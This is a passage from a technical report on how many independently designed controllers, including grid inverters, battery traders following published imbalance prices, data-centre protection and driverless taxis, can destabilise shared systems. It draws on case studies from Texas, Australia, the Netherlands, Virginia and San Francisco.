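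South Texas had another such event in 2023. ReliabilityFirst's *Managing System Oscillations in the ERCOT System* (2024) lists it as involving the same combination of type 3 turbines and series capacitors. It lasted 1.2 seconds, and power swung by as much as 1,275 megawatts, according to ISON's *Sub-Synchronous Oscillation System Events* (2025), a summary of a meeting of system operators. ERCOT still could not recreate several of the oscillations on its grid with the manufacturers' models.

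### Weak grids

Two kinds of control recur in the investigations of weak-grid oscillations.

An inverter's *phase-locked loop* is software that tracks the timing of the grid's voltage wave so that the inverter can supply current in step with it. The inverter's current barely affects the wave on a strong grid, but on a weak grid it shifts the wave, the loop follows the shift, and the inverter adjusts its current again. Research reviewed by Cheng and colleagues found that fast phase-locked loops can become unstable in this way, either alone or together with the inverter's current control. Slow loops can interact with the slower controls for power and voltage, which tends to produce oscillations below 10 hertz.

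Voltage control can also cause oscillations. In 2011, a Texas wind farm oscillated at 4 hertz when maintenance took one of its two lines out of service. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues built a small model in which the farm's central controller measures the voltage and sends the turbines a command for reactive power, which arrives about 0.1 seconds later. Raising the loop gain in the model by a factor of about 2.6, through either the controller's setting or a weaker grid, starts an oscillation at 2 hertz. With a slightly different controller, the oscillation started at a factor of 2.9 and had a frequency of 4.6 hertz, closer to the 4 hertz recorded in Texas.

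The Texas case also seemed to contradict published theory, which recommended fast voltage control on weak grids, because ERCOT found that slowing the control helped. According to the survey, the theory was about control inside each inverter, where delays are negligible, while the Texas problem lay in the farm's central controller. However, the model cannot show why such oscillations are usually worse when a plant is producing a lot of power.

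Wind farms on a weak grid in Xinjiang, in western China, oscillated at 30 hertz even when they exported only 5 megawatts. On July 1, 2015, the oscillation spread across the grid and happened to match a frequency at which the generator shafts of a distant thermal power plant twist. Protective relays shut those generators down, and the power sent over a high-voltage direct-current link fell from 4,500 to 3,000 megawatts. Researchers suspect that a poorly designed phase-locked loop in the wind farms' controls caused the oscillation.

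In Great Britain, the Hornsea offshore wind farm showed poorly damped 9-hertz oscillations on August 9, 2019. Ten minutes later, lightning struck a transmission line, and the line's disconnection weakened the grid at the farm's connection point. The oscillations no longer died out, and most of the turbines disconnected, leaving the 799-megawatt farm producing about 60 megawatts. Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019) quotes a report in which the farm's owner, Ørsted, attributed this to an unexpected response of the control system to an insufficiently damped resonance.

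A gas-fired power station cut its output within seconds of Hornsea doing so. National Grid ESO (2020), then the British system operator, put the combined loss at 1,378 megawatts, more than the 1,000 megawatts of automatic backup it was holding. The grid's frequency fell below its normal range. Investigators traced the wind farm's part to badly tuned voltage control, and the maker updated the software. Hornsea's instability was between one farm and the grid, so it is weaker evidence about neighbouring controllers than the Australian case that became acute a month later.

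### The West Murray zone

The West Murray zone covers parts of north-western Victoria and south-western New South Wales. It has plenty of sun and wind, but it is about 500 kilometres from the nearest major centre of demand and far from the conventional power stations that would strengthen its grid. The zone's Bannerton, Broken Hill, Gannawarra, Karadoc and Wemen solar farms all met the connection requirements of their time. According to RenewEconomy's *New modelling exposed grid problems that forced solar farms to cut output*, all five were approved before rules introduced in 2017 required an assessment of a new plant's effect on system strength. Broken Hill had been running since 2015.

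In 2019, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) simulated the wider network with the inverter maker's models included. The simulation predicted that losing a single 220-kilovolt line would set five solar farms oscillating, and that the oscillations would continue beyond the legal limits. pv magazine's *Australia's AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019) reported that AEMO halved the farms' permitted output on September 13. The farms had a combined capacity of more than 350 megawatts.

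AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) reports that some of the instability arose only when several farms were online, because each farm's response to the fault worsened the responses of the others. Disconnecting some of the inverters made the oscillations smaller, but reducing the farms' power while leaving every inverter connected did not. Badrzadeh's AEMO presentation, *Power system operation with high share of inverter-based resources*, reports that even reducing the power to zero had a negligible effect.

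This is consistent with the arithmetic of shared corrections, because an inverter that delivers no power can still measure the voltage and respond to it. Only disconnecting the inverter removes its share of the loop gain, so AEMO limited the number of connected inverters as well as the output. The real network was more complicated than the one-line equation, because the farms' reactive power did not all move in step with the voltage and some farms had much more influence than others.

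On November 30 and December 1, AEMO and the network companies switched lines on the real grid to check the simulation. The predicted oscillations appeared, even though half the inverters were already disconnected. AEMO concluded that more inverters might have to be disconnected.

Meanwhile, AEMO postponed final approvals for new plants in the area because it had no stable starting point for assessing them. AEMO's *West Murray Technical Forum* (2020) lists five plants being commissioned, 15 committed projects and 25 applications. These add up to the "some 45" halted projects in pv magazine's *Collaborative digital fixes for the energy transition* (2020). The owners of the five solar farms said they were losing A$1 million in revenue a day.

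One remedy was to install synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that strengthen the grid. RenewEconomy put their average cost at A$25 million. The parties chose to change the inverters' software instead. All five farms used inverters from the German maker SMA, whose engineers worked with AEMO, the network companies and modelling experts to find settings that suited the whole group and kept each farm within its own performance standard.

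Cheng and colleagues report that the changes included new phase-locked loop settings and an additional fast loop for reactive current. SMA's head of service in Australia told pv magazine that the company had made small firmware changes at many plants before, but this was an entirely new way of controlling the inverter's response to the grid. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Webinar* (2020) dates the approvals to late March. In April, the teams carried out 12 tests at individual farms and four across the network within five days. AEMO provisionally lifted the limits on April 24, according to its *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020).

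West Murray is the clearest recorded case of plants that passed individual assessment but failed as a group. It is weaker evidence about independent developers, because the inverters came from the same maker and presumably shared much of their design. Only the farms' approvals and settings were independent. Having a single maker also made the repair easier, since one engineering team could change all five plants.

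### Differing dates and frequencies

Published accounts of these oscillations disagree on their dates and frequency. Cheng and colleagues report oscillations at 7 hertz from 2015 to 2019. *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024) gives 8 hertz and 2018. Badrzadeh gives a range of 7 to 10 hertz. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023) gives a range of 7 to 12 hertz and reports that the oscillations appeared in 2019, first in simulations and then in tests on the network.

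The frequencies of 7 and 8 hertz are compatible, because the frequency of this kind of oscillation changes with the state of the grid and both values are within AEMO's range. The dates probably refer to different events. A similar oscillation was observed in 2015, when Broken Hill was the only one of the five farms operating. The 2018 date may refer to an event on the network that the earlier documents do not describe. The five-farm problem was discovered and confirmed in 2019.

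The West Murray figures also need converting before they can be compared with those from Texas. They describe how fast the size of the voltage rises and falls, whereas the Texas figures come from the current wave itself. On a 50-hertz grid, an 8-hertz swing in the size of the voltage appears in the voltage wave as components at 42 and 58 hertz.

### A second oscillation in the same place

Four months after the repair, on August 20, 2020, a line in the zone tripped because of a wrong protection setting. Within seconds, the voltage began to oscillate at about 19 hertz, and the oscillation lasted half a minute. More episodes followed at 15 to 20 hertz, many without any visible disturbance. The voltage swings were small, at most 2.2% peak to peak, but one episode lasted 45 minutes.

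AEMO tried to find the source by elimination. The oscillations continued when operators put a large voltage-regulating device on manual control, and they occurred while a direct-current link was disconnected. They also occurred at least three times while the Wemen solar farm had tripped, was disconnected or was producing no power. They showed no consistent connection with changes in local demand. In February 2023, AEMO still had not identified a clear cause.

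AEMO found one with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States. AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) describes how they scanned models of three unnamed solar farms by injecting small disturbances at many frequencies. They first scanned each farm alone. In weak sunlight, each had a poorly damped resonance near 17 hertz and would become unstable on a sufficiently weak grid. But by the usual calculation, the grid at all three sites was much stronger than that, so testing each farm alone at the calculated strength would not have explained the oscillations.

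They then put the farms into a model of the whole area.

| Solar farms 1 and 2 | Solar farm 3 | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Both on, strong sunlight | On, weak sunlight | 17 hertz, dies out |
| Both off | On, weak sunlight | 17 hertz, dies out slowly |
| Farm 1 on in weak sunlight, farm 2 off | On, weak sunlight | 17 hertz, persists |
| Both on, weak sunlight | On, weak sunlight | 17 hertz, persists |
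| Both on, weak sunlight | Off | 23 hertz, dies out |

In weak sunlight, farms 1 and 2 together created a well-damped oscillation at 23 hertz. When farm 3 joined them, the oscillation slowed to 17 hertz and its damping became slightly negative. Farms 1 and 2 had weakened the grid that farm 3 was connected to at the frequencies relevant to the oscillation. The usual measure of grid strength did not show this because it covers only 50 hertz.

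AEMO identified farm 3 as the main contributor because the 17-hertz oscillation never appeared without it. But farm 3 was stable, though barely, when the other two farms were off, so the cause was partly a weakness in farm 3 and partly its interaction with the others. The repair only needed to address the first of these. The owner, the network company, AEMO and the inverter maker changed farm 3's controls, which removed its 17-hertz resonance, and by July 2025 the new settings were working as expected.

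The role of weak sunlight also helps explain the timing of earlier episodes. Many happened early in the morning or late in the afternoon, and the 45-minute one began at about 7 p.m. in August, when Wemen was producing only about 2 megawatts. A test at full output, the obvious condition to check first, would have missed the problem.

### Fixed controls and learned ones

A learned policy inside an inverter would produce the same oscillations if it responded to voltage or current as these controls did. The methods of diagnosis would also partly apply. AEMO measured how the makers' models responded without being able to see inside them, and the same approach should work for a trained policy if the policy stays fixed and the tests cover enough operating conditions. A developer who supplied the policy itself instead of a simplified model would remove one source of the errors seen in Texas, but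 errors in the modelled hardware and grid would remain.

A neural network controller would be harder to repair. In West Murray, SMA's engineers could change the phase-locked loop and add a control loop while keeping the rest of the design. At Hornsea, the maker could correct the voltage control. A trained neural network usually has no single setting that corresponds to either. Its developer would probably have to retrain it with models of the neighbouring plants, if the neighbours were willing to share them. Retraining can also change how the network responds in conditions that had caused no trouble, so the earlier tests would need repeating. The five West Murray farms waited seven months for their repair, even though their controls were hand-designed and came from a single maker.

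The controls also stayed the same during the investigation, so AEMO could predict an oscillation in September, produce it on the network in November and test a fix in April. If the controllers had kept learning in service, the oscillation might have changed before the investigators finished measuring it.

This record may be a poor guide to the learned controllers now in use, because they act more slowly. The inverter controls behind these events act within fractions of a second. The learned agents in the East China control centre work from five-minute snapshots, so they are far too slow to take part in a 7-hertz or 17-hertz oscillation. If controllers like these destabilised one another, the swings would take minutes or hours.

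## Automated traders and batteries that follow one price signal

In November 2024, the Dutch grid operator TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 gigawatt in the power it was using to balance supply and demand, with swings lasting minutes. Fast plants with different owners were responding to the same published figures, and their combined response was too strong, creating feedback through a price. The owners keep their trading software private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it follows learned policies rather than fixed rules.

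### Earning money by being out of balance

Every plant and customer on a European grid belongs to the portfolio of a *balance responsible party*, a company that is financially liable for the difference between its scheduled and actual electricity volumes. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, explain how several countries calculate what these companies owe. The accounts run in periods of 15 minutes. During each period, the system operator covers a shortage by paying reserve plants to produce more, or removes a surplus by having them produce less. The price of this balancing energy sets the *imbalance price*, C. A company that supplied E megawatt-hours more than it had scheduled receives

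C × E.

If the result is negative, the company pays. Suppose the grid is short of power and the price is €200 per megawatt-hour. A company that supplied 2.5 megawatt-hours less than scheduled pays €500, and one that supplied 2.5 more receives €500. When the grid has a surplus, the price can fall below zero. At −€200, a battery that charges with 2.5 megawatt-hours more than scheduled earns €500.

A company can therefore make money by deliberately deviating from its schedule in the direction that helps the grid, a practice called *passive balancing*. TenneT explains that companies can do this because they have live data on the balancing energy in use. TenneT's *Balance delta* table adds one line per minute, a snapshot of the power TenneT is requesting and the highest and lowest prices of the active bids. The final accounts use data from every four seconds, so a bid active only between two snapshots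 can set the price without appearing in the table.

The Dutch rules also discourage deliberate deviations. If TenneT activates energy in both directions during a quarter-hour, and its requests rise and fall instead of moving steadily one way, it declares *regulation state 2*. Companies that supplied too little then pay the price for upward energy, while those that supplied too much receive the price for downward energy, which is normally lower. A deliberate deviation in either direction is therefore likely to lose money. Belgium and Germany instead apply one price to everyone.

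### The loop through the price

The loop starts when a shortage raises the price. The published table shows the higher price a few minutes later, automated plants respond, and their response changes the imbalance that sets the next price.

Suppose the grid is 300 megawatts short, the published figures lag by two minutes, and 600 megawatts of batteries discharge fully whenever the latest figure shows a shortage. After two minutes the shortage appears in the figures and all the batteries switch on, which creates a surplus of 300 megawatts. Two minutes later the surplus appears and they all switch off, so the shortage returns. The grid keeps switching between shortage and surplus every two minutes for as long as the original shortage lasts. With only 200 megawatts of batteries, the same rule would cut the shortage to 100 megawatts and leave it there. Half of the 600 megawatts would remove the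 shortage exactly, but the owners can't tell from the published figures which half should respond.

Reserves can make the swing larger. According to Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, TenneT cannot make its balancing products respond faster than 20% of their capacity per minute, so full delivery takes about five minutes. Batteries can respond far faster, so they may already have turned a shortage into a surplus while the reserves TenneT called on are still increasing their output, which adds to the surplus. In February 2025, TenneT told the market's trade bodies that the effect reinforces itself whenever the market responds faster than TenneT's balancing products.

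### The Dutch oscillations

In a March 2025 letter to the Dutch regulator, Netbeheer Nederland reported that the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 gigawatt between 8 and 10 one morning. Over the same two hours, measurements showed four large grid users switching on and off very fast and at the same times, which made the weather an unlikely explanation. TenneT saw this behaviour mainly when prices for downward regulation were low, which is when a wind or solar farm can gain by cutting its output.

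The letter also compares the imbalance in each minute with the average for its quarter-hour. The typical gap rose from about 40 megawatts in November and December 2023 to about 60 in July and August 2024. Some of that increase may be seasonal, since solar output is much higher in summer. On the most extreme days, regulation state 2, the brake in the pricing rules, applied about 75% of the time but did not stop the swings.

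The swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid, and other countries' operators repeatedly complained to TenneT. TenneT warned in its November 2024 statement that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent" (quoted in Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*).

TenneT's quickest countermeasure was to lengthen the delay on its published data from two minutes to five, starting at 9 a.m. on December 3, 2024. It called this temporary and intended to return to the shorter delay once the oscillations were manageable. Lips and Lens report that TenneT also enlarged its reserves and redesigned the controller that activates them. By February 2025, it had seen a slight improvement, but the swings were still larger than it could manage well. TenneT's public page about the table gives the delay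 only as "a few minutes".

Lips and Lens list a fourth measure, a limit on how fast plants may change their output, but it never took effect. Netbeheer Nederland proposed it to the regulator in March 2025. The proposal would have limited any plant, battery or flexible consumer responding to the published table to changes of 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 megawatts per minute if its capacity exceeded 500 megawatts. Equipment that could not meet the limit would have had to stop responding to the table. The 20% figure matched the speed of TenneT's reserves.

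Two trade bodies, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, agreed that the swings were a problem but advised against the limit. They argued that it would not stay effective because the amount of fast equipment was growing quickly. The oscillations they described were 1 to 1.5 gigawatts within a few minutes, and 5 gigawatts of batteries operating within the limit could still change their output by 1 gigawatt every minute.

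The trade bodies also objected that the limit would be hard to enforce. It covered only responses to the published table, so a company could still change its plants' output at full speed to correct its own portfolio or to follow a grid operator's instruction. An inspector would have to establish why a battery had changed its output, but the measurements show only that it did. They added that nobody knew exactly which companies were causing the oscillations.

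The regulator had similar doubts and could not see how the grid operators would check that a plant was responding to the table. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026) withdrew the proposal on January 15, 2026, and promised a broader proposal later that year, with more attention to enforcement.

### A game between two traders

The Dutch data cannot show whether careful companies would have avoided the overshoot. Lips and Lens studied this with a simulated grid set up to represent Germany's. A power station fails and leaves the grid 200 megawatts short. Two companies each have a 150-megawatt plant available and must decide whether to respond. If one responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 megawatts, but if both do, the grid has a surplus of 100 megawatts.

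A company that responds alone gains g, and if both respond, each loses l. The table gives company A's payoff first.

| | B stays on schedule | B responds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays on schedule** | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| **A responds** | g, 0 | −l, −l |

The grid does best when exactly one of the two companies responds. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither company can then do better by changing its own choice. But there are two such outcomes, one for each company, and identical companies that cannot communicate have no way to choose between them.

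There is also an equilibrium in which each company responds at random. Suppose B responds with probability p. If A responds, its average payoff is (1 − p)g − pl, and if A stays on schedule it gets 0. The two are equal when

p = g / (g + l).

If both companies respond with this probability, neither can improve its average payoff, and they overshoot together with probability p². Lips and Lens calculated g and l from the simulated prices. With German pricing, slow plants and a decision ten minutes into the quarter-hour, g was 0.27 and l was 0.11 on their scale. This gives p ≈ 0.71 and p² ≈ 0.50, so about half of such events would end in an overreaction. The next table gives p² for each case they examined. At a rate of 400% per minute, a plant reaches full output in 15 seconds.

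| Time of decision | Plant's speed per minute | Overreaction, German pricing | Overreaction, Dutch pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 400% | 14% | 13% |
| 1 minute | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| 5 minutes | 400% | 38% | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 400% | 49% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Decisions made late in the quarter-hour are riskier for the grid because each company could lose less by responding, so it can respond more often. Ten minutes in, the reserves have already been covering a shortage for most of the period, so a late surplus changes the final price less. Slower plants have a similar effect, which is an argument against limiting how fast plants can change their output. But slower plants also make the overshoot develop more slowly and give the reserves time to follow, and Lips and Lens judge a limit of 20% per minute to be good for stability overall.

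### When both traders learn

Real companies do not solve for an equilibrium, so Lips and Lens also had simulated traders learn from repeated play. Each trader keeps one score for responding and another for staying on schedule. After a batch of games, it updates the scores with the payoffs it received and, at a lower weight, the payoffs the other choice would have brought. The scores then set the probability of each choice.

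In the most fully described example, one trader learned to respond almost every time and the other only rarely. When traders decided one minute into the period under Dutch pricing, the chance of an overreaction was above 10% at times early in learning and fell below 5% by the end.

They then varied the learning rule and the starting scores. The results depended mainly on how strictly the traders followed their scores. Traders who always took the option with the higher score overshot together in at most 0.5% of cases on average. Traders who chose with some randomness did so in 14% to 26% of cases on average, depending on the pricing and timing, and in more than half of cases under some settings. Two traders choosing by coin toss would overshoot together 25% of the time, so part of this risk comes from the randomness rather than from what the traders learned.

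Learning always settled in this game, without endless cycles or chaos. But the traders could settle on strategies that regularly overshot, because both earned enough overall that neither had reason to change. A new pricing rule or competitor can restart the learning, and the risk may rise until the learning settles again.

These simulated traders were not independently trained. They learned by playing against each other, so each had the chance to discover how the other behaved. The game also covers only one decision by two companies and leaves out the size of the overshoot. A real oscillation requires repeated decisions, which Lips and Lens leave to later work.

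### What happens as more batteries join

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates batteries in the Belgian market that respond to the published price and, by responding, change it. The simulation adds these batteries to the recorded imbalance for every minute of 2023, and they receive each price two minutes late. Each minute, the simulation works out the new imbalance, activates the cheapest reserves, and calculates the next price.

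Each battery follows a fixed rule and does not learn. It discharges at full power when the price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power when the price is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing. The researchers set the thresholds in advance from 2022 prices, with different values for owners who accept more or less risk. The rule does not account for the battery's own effect on the price or for the other batteries.

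Adding 200 megawatts of batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut the cost of balancing by around 12.5%. Above 200 megawatts costs rose again, and from 450 megawatts they were higher than with no added batteries. The whole increase in activation costs came from overshoots, which the operator had to correct with reserves.

These capacities are in addition to whatever was already responding to prices in Belgium in 2023, because the recorded imbalances include those responses. 450 megawatts is therefore not a limit on total passive balancing in Belgium. The simulation also leaves out reserve sharing with neighbouring countries, which might absorb some of the overshoot.

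The pricing formula made a modest difference, though costs followed the same broad pattern under all three formulas tested. Belgium's formula at the time based the price on the most expensive reserve, which produced strong signals and more responses. This kept costs lower while there were few batteries. Once battery capacity reached 300 megawatts, a formula that averages the prices of the reserves was cheapest, probably because it produced fewer extreme prices and so triggered fewer batteries at once.

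### Why quarter-hour accounts hide the swings

As Bruninx and colleagues added batteries, the imbalance measured each minute grew clearly worse, but the 15-minute average barely changed. The example of the 600 megawatts of batteries shows why. Over 15 minutes, the grid is 300 megawatts short for eight minutes and has a 300-megawatt surplus for seven. The average is a shortage of only 20 megawatts, although the grid is never closer than 300 megawatts to balance.

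The payments also depend on total energy over the whole period. A battery that delivers 100 megawatts for the last three minutes earns the same as one that delivers 20 megawatts for the full 15 minutes, because both supply 5 megawatt-hours. But the first gives the grid a sudden jump of 100 megawatts. Owners have a reason to wait, because the final price is easier to predict near the end of the period. Tolstrup and colleagues report that many batteries doing this at once can cause large deviations within the quarter-hour.

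This also helps explain why the simulated owners kept making money after the system's costs began to rise. With a single price, if a quarter-hour ends with a net shortage, a battery receives the shortage price for everything it discharged, including what it delivered while the grid was in surplus. The operator pays for the extra reserves, which the settlement payments did not fully cover. Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first 200 megawatts joined and more slowly after that, but it stayed positive beyond 450 megawatts. An owner who stopped responding would lose that income and barely reduce the swings.

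With at least 100 megawatts of batteries, the most risk-averse owners earned more than those with medium thresholds. Their batteries waited for more extreme prices, when an overshoot was less likely. That might encourage owners to choose safer thresholds, but the researchers held the thresholds fixed, so the results do not show whether owners would.

### Whether a longer delay helps

TenneT lengthened the delay to make the result of responding less certain, hoping that fewer companies would respond. Lips and Lens consider this counterproductive because companies that receive the data later may also decide later in the quarter-hour, when overreactions are most likely in their model. They recommend making possible gains and losses clear as early as possible and giving companies a way to communicate so that they can take turns.

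The stability limit for old measurements supports the same conclusion. For traders who correct a fixed share of the imbalance every minute, the limit falls from 0.62 to 0.28 when the delay grows from two minutes to five. The longer delay would make the loop more stable only if it cut the total response by more than about 54%. With on–off batteries like those in the example, the longer delay leaves the size of the swing unchanged and lengthens each full cycle from four minutes to ten.

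The slight improvement TenneT saw by February 2025 fits both views, because the benefit of fewer companies responding may have outweighed the harm from older data. VEMW, which represents business energy users, said at the time that companies had been responding less because the benefits no longer justified the burden, but it did not name the delay as the reason. TenneT had also changed its reserves and its controller, and two winter months are a short test for a problem that occurs mainly when power is cheap.

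The trade bodies wanted the opposite, for TenneT to publish the imbalance in real time. TenneT agreed that companies might then slow down before they overshot, but refused because they could also use live data to push the imbalance the other way when that suited them and hurt their competitors. Instead, it was looking at publishing every 30 seconds, adding a measure of how strongly the system was oscillating, and switching the table off during oscillations.

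### Benefits and risks

TenneT could have stopped the feedback by no longer publishing its table. Netbeheer Nederland rejected that option because without passive balancing, TenneT would have to buy and activate far more balancing energy. This would draw on flexible plants that the grid also needs to relieve congestion and to meet demand when supply is scarce.

Belgium has the longest favourable record with passive balancing. Its system operator, Elia, introduced a single imbalance price in January 2012. By the middle of that year, greenhouse owners with small heat and power plants had begun to follow the price without being asked, and their support reached 200 megawatts. Larger companies joined after Elia changed its contracts in 2013. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Belgium has since absorbed a large expansion of wind and solar power, while its imbalances returned to their 2009 level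 and its contracted reserves stayed stable. Better forecasts and more active short-term trading probably contributed to these results alongside passive balancing.

A ban on passive balancing would be hard to enforce. Germany does not formally allow the practice, but Tolstrup and colleagues found strong signs that companies do it anyway, because it is profitable under a single price. European rules also require operators to publish the state of their system within 30 minutes, and companies with good forecasts can act on delayed data. A ban might mainly exclude small companies that depend on the published figures.

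Whether the benefits outweigh the risks therefore depends on how much fast equipment follows the same signal. In the Belgian simulation, the first 200 megawatts clearly helped, and the next few hundred undid the gain. Belgium's good record began with a few hundred megawatts of greenhouse plants, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with several gigawatts of batteries. Elia appears to share that concern. It is considering limits on how fast batteries may ramp and plans to publish price forecasts to guide responses and avoid oscillations. Companies that take part in Belgium must have physical plants, unlike financial traders, and Elia can order them back to their schedules.

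The price is also becoming a less reliable guide to local conditions. Operators share automatic reserves across borders through a European platform called PICASSO. When Dutch reserves are cheaper, the platform may use them to cover a neighbour's shortage, which can increase the imbalance in the Netherlands. Prices may then rise for reasons that have little to do with the local grid, and a controller whose thresholds or policy were fitted to older prices could respond when no help is needed.

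Dutch grid operators are also concerned about trading algorithms that respond to one another. TenneT has published companies' bids for balancing energy while rivals could still change theirs. Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel publicatie* (2026) proposes publishing bids only once they are final, because automated systems could otherwise adapt their bids to those of competitors and influence the price. The proposal does not report that any algorithm has done this. The regulator, ACM, has drafted a decision approving the change.

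## Many units reacting identically to one disturbance

The batteries in the Dutch and Belgian markets caused trouble through a loop, because their combined response changed the price they were following. A common-mode response, where many units do the same thing at once, can strain a shared system without a loop. If a thousand batteries start charging at midnight because they share a timer setting, demand on the grid jumps, even if no battery measures the result. Such a response typically produces a single jump instead of a growing oscillation.

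### How correlation sets the size of the response

Suppose an area has 100 data centres drawing 30 megawatts each, and each has a 10% chance of disconnecting when a nearby line fails. The average loss per failure is 300 megawatts whether or not the sites behave alike, but the spread around that average depends on whether they do.

A single site loses either 30 megawatts or nothing, so the standard deviation of its loss is s = 30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 9 megawatts. If the responses of any two sites have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss for N sites is

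s √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

The spread is s√N when the sites are independent (ρ = 0) and sN when they are identical (ρ = 1). The table gives the spread in megawatts.

| Correlation between sites | 100 sites | 400 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 127 | 402 |
| 0.1 | 297 | 1,151 |
| 1 | 900 | 3,600 |

With enough sites, even a weak correlation ρ between them accounts for most of the variance in how many disconnect, because the term with ρ grows with N² and the other only with N. The probability of an extreme event differs far more between independent and identical sites than the spread does. The chance that at least half of the 100 sites disconnect together is less than one in 10²³ if they are independent and one in ten if they are identical. Testing one site can establish its 10% chance of disconnecting but can't measure ρ.

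### Why data centres leave the grid together

The best-documented cases involve data centres. Some of these sites run AI, but the equipment that disconnected them was conventional protection with fixed settings, not an AI controller.

A short circuit on a power line pulls down the voltage nearby until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over during such a dip. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that battery systems normally return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. In rotary systems, a flywheel carries the load while a diesel engine starts, and someone typically has to switch the site back by hand.

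Some sites also count dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within one minute, staying on it until staff reconnect them. This is sensible for a single building, since repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail. But they can also come from normal line operation. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so breakers automatically reconnect the line after a pause. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip.

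At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, causing a permanent fault. The fault and the breakers' attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage dips, at 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of data centre load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70, which makes the average loss roughly 21 megawatts per site.

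With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 7% above normal. The grid's frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Operators at Dominion Energy, the local utility, removed nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to bring the voltage down, according to slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026).

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the sites' counters. The breakers would have made the same attempts whatever the data centres did, so the influence ran only one way. The loss also depended heavily on the counters' setting. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five dips in a minute would not have triggered, nor would one set to three dips in 15 seconds.

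### The loss of 3,800 megawatts in 2026

PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, had a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. Early reports put the second loss at more than 3,000 megawatts, and *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800. The presentation includes Dominion's preliminary timeline.

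| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | A 230-kilovolt line disconnects after a conductor pulls out of its fitting; an immediate attempt to reconnect it fails |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Attempts from each end of the line fail |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 megawatts of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Final attempts fail, and the line stays disconnected |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 megawatts leaves |

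Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. The two losses add up to more than 3,800 megawatts, which exceeds the net fall of 3,779 megawatts, perhaps because some load returned between them. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors picked up voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

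The second wave was a cascade, in which one set of units triggers the next, as well as a common-mode response. According to PJM, the first group raised the voltage by leaving, and the high voltage then caused the second group to leave. The sites that left did not return immediately, so the cascade did not become an oscillation. NERC warns that an uncontrolled return of many sites could also cause problems.

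It is not yet clear whether counters also caused the 2026 loss. Wharton considers the sites' ride-through performance (their ability to stay connected during a voltage disturbance) the likely cause and does not mention counting. The timing would fit counters, because the first wave came eight seconds after what was probably the third dip. But sites that could not tolerate even one or two dips could have produced much the same record.

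These losses have grown along with the industry. Owens (2026) lists four in Ireland, which rose in size from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 megawatts in May 2025. NERC issued an alert about such loads in May 2026 and is drafting mandatory standards.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

Driverless taxis are a more relevant example because they use trained models for at least part of their driving. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Vehicles from Waymo, the city's largest driverless taxi company, stopped in traffic lanes and at junctions.

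Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers.

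According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator, signals began to fail at around noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The vehicle drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the others. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

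The delay could appear suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, vehicles wait only briefly. At twelve, the queue grows by two vehicles every minute, so after an hour 120 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

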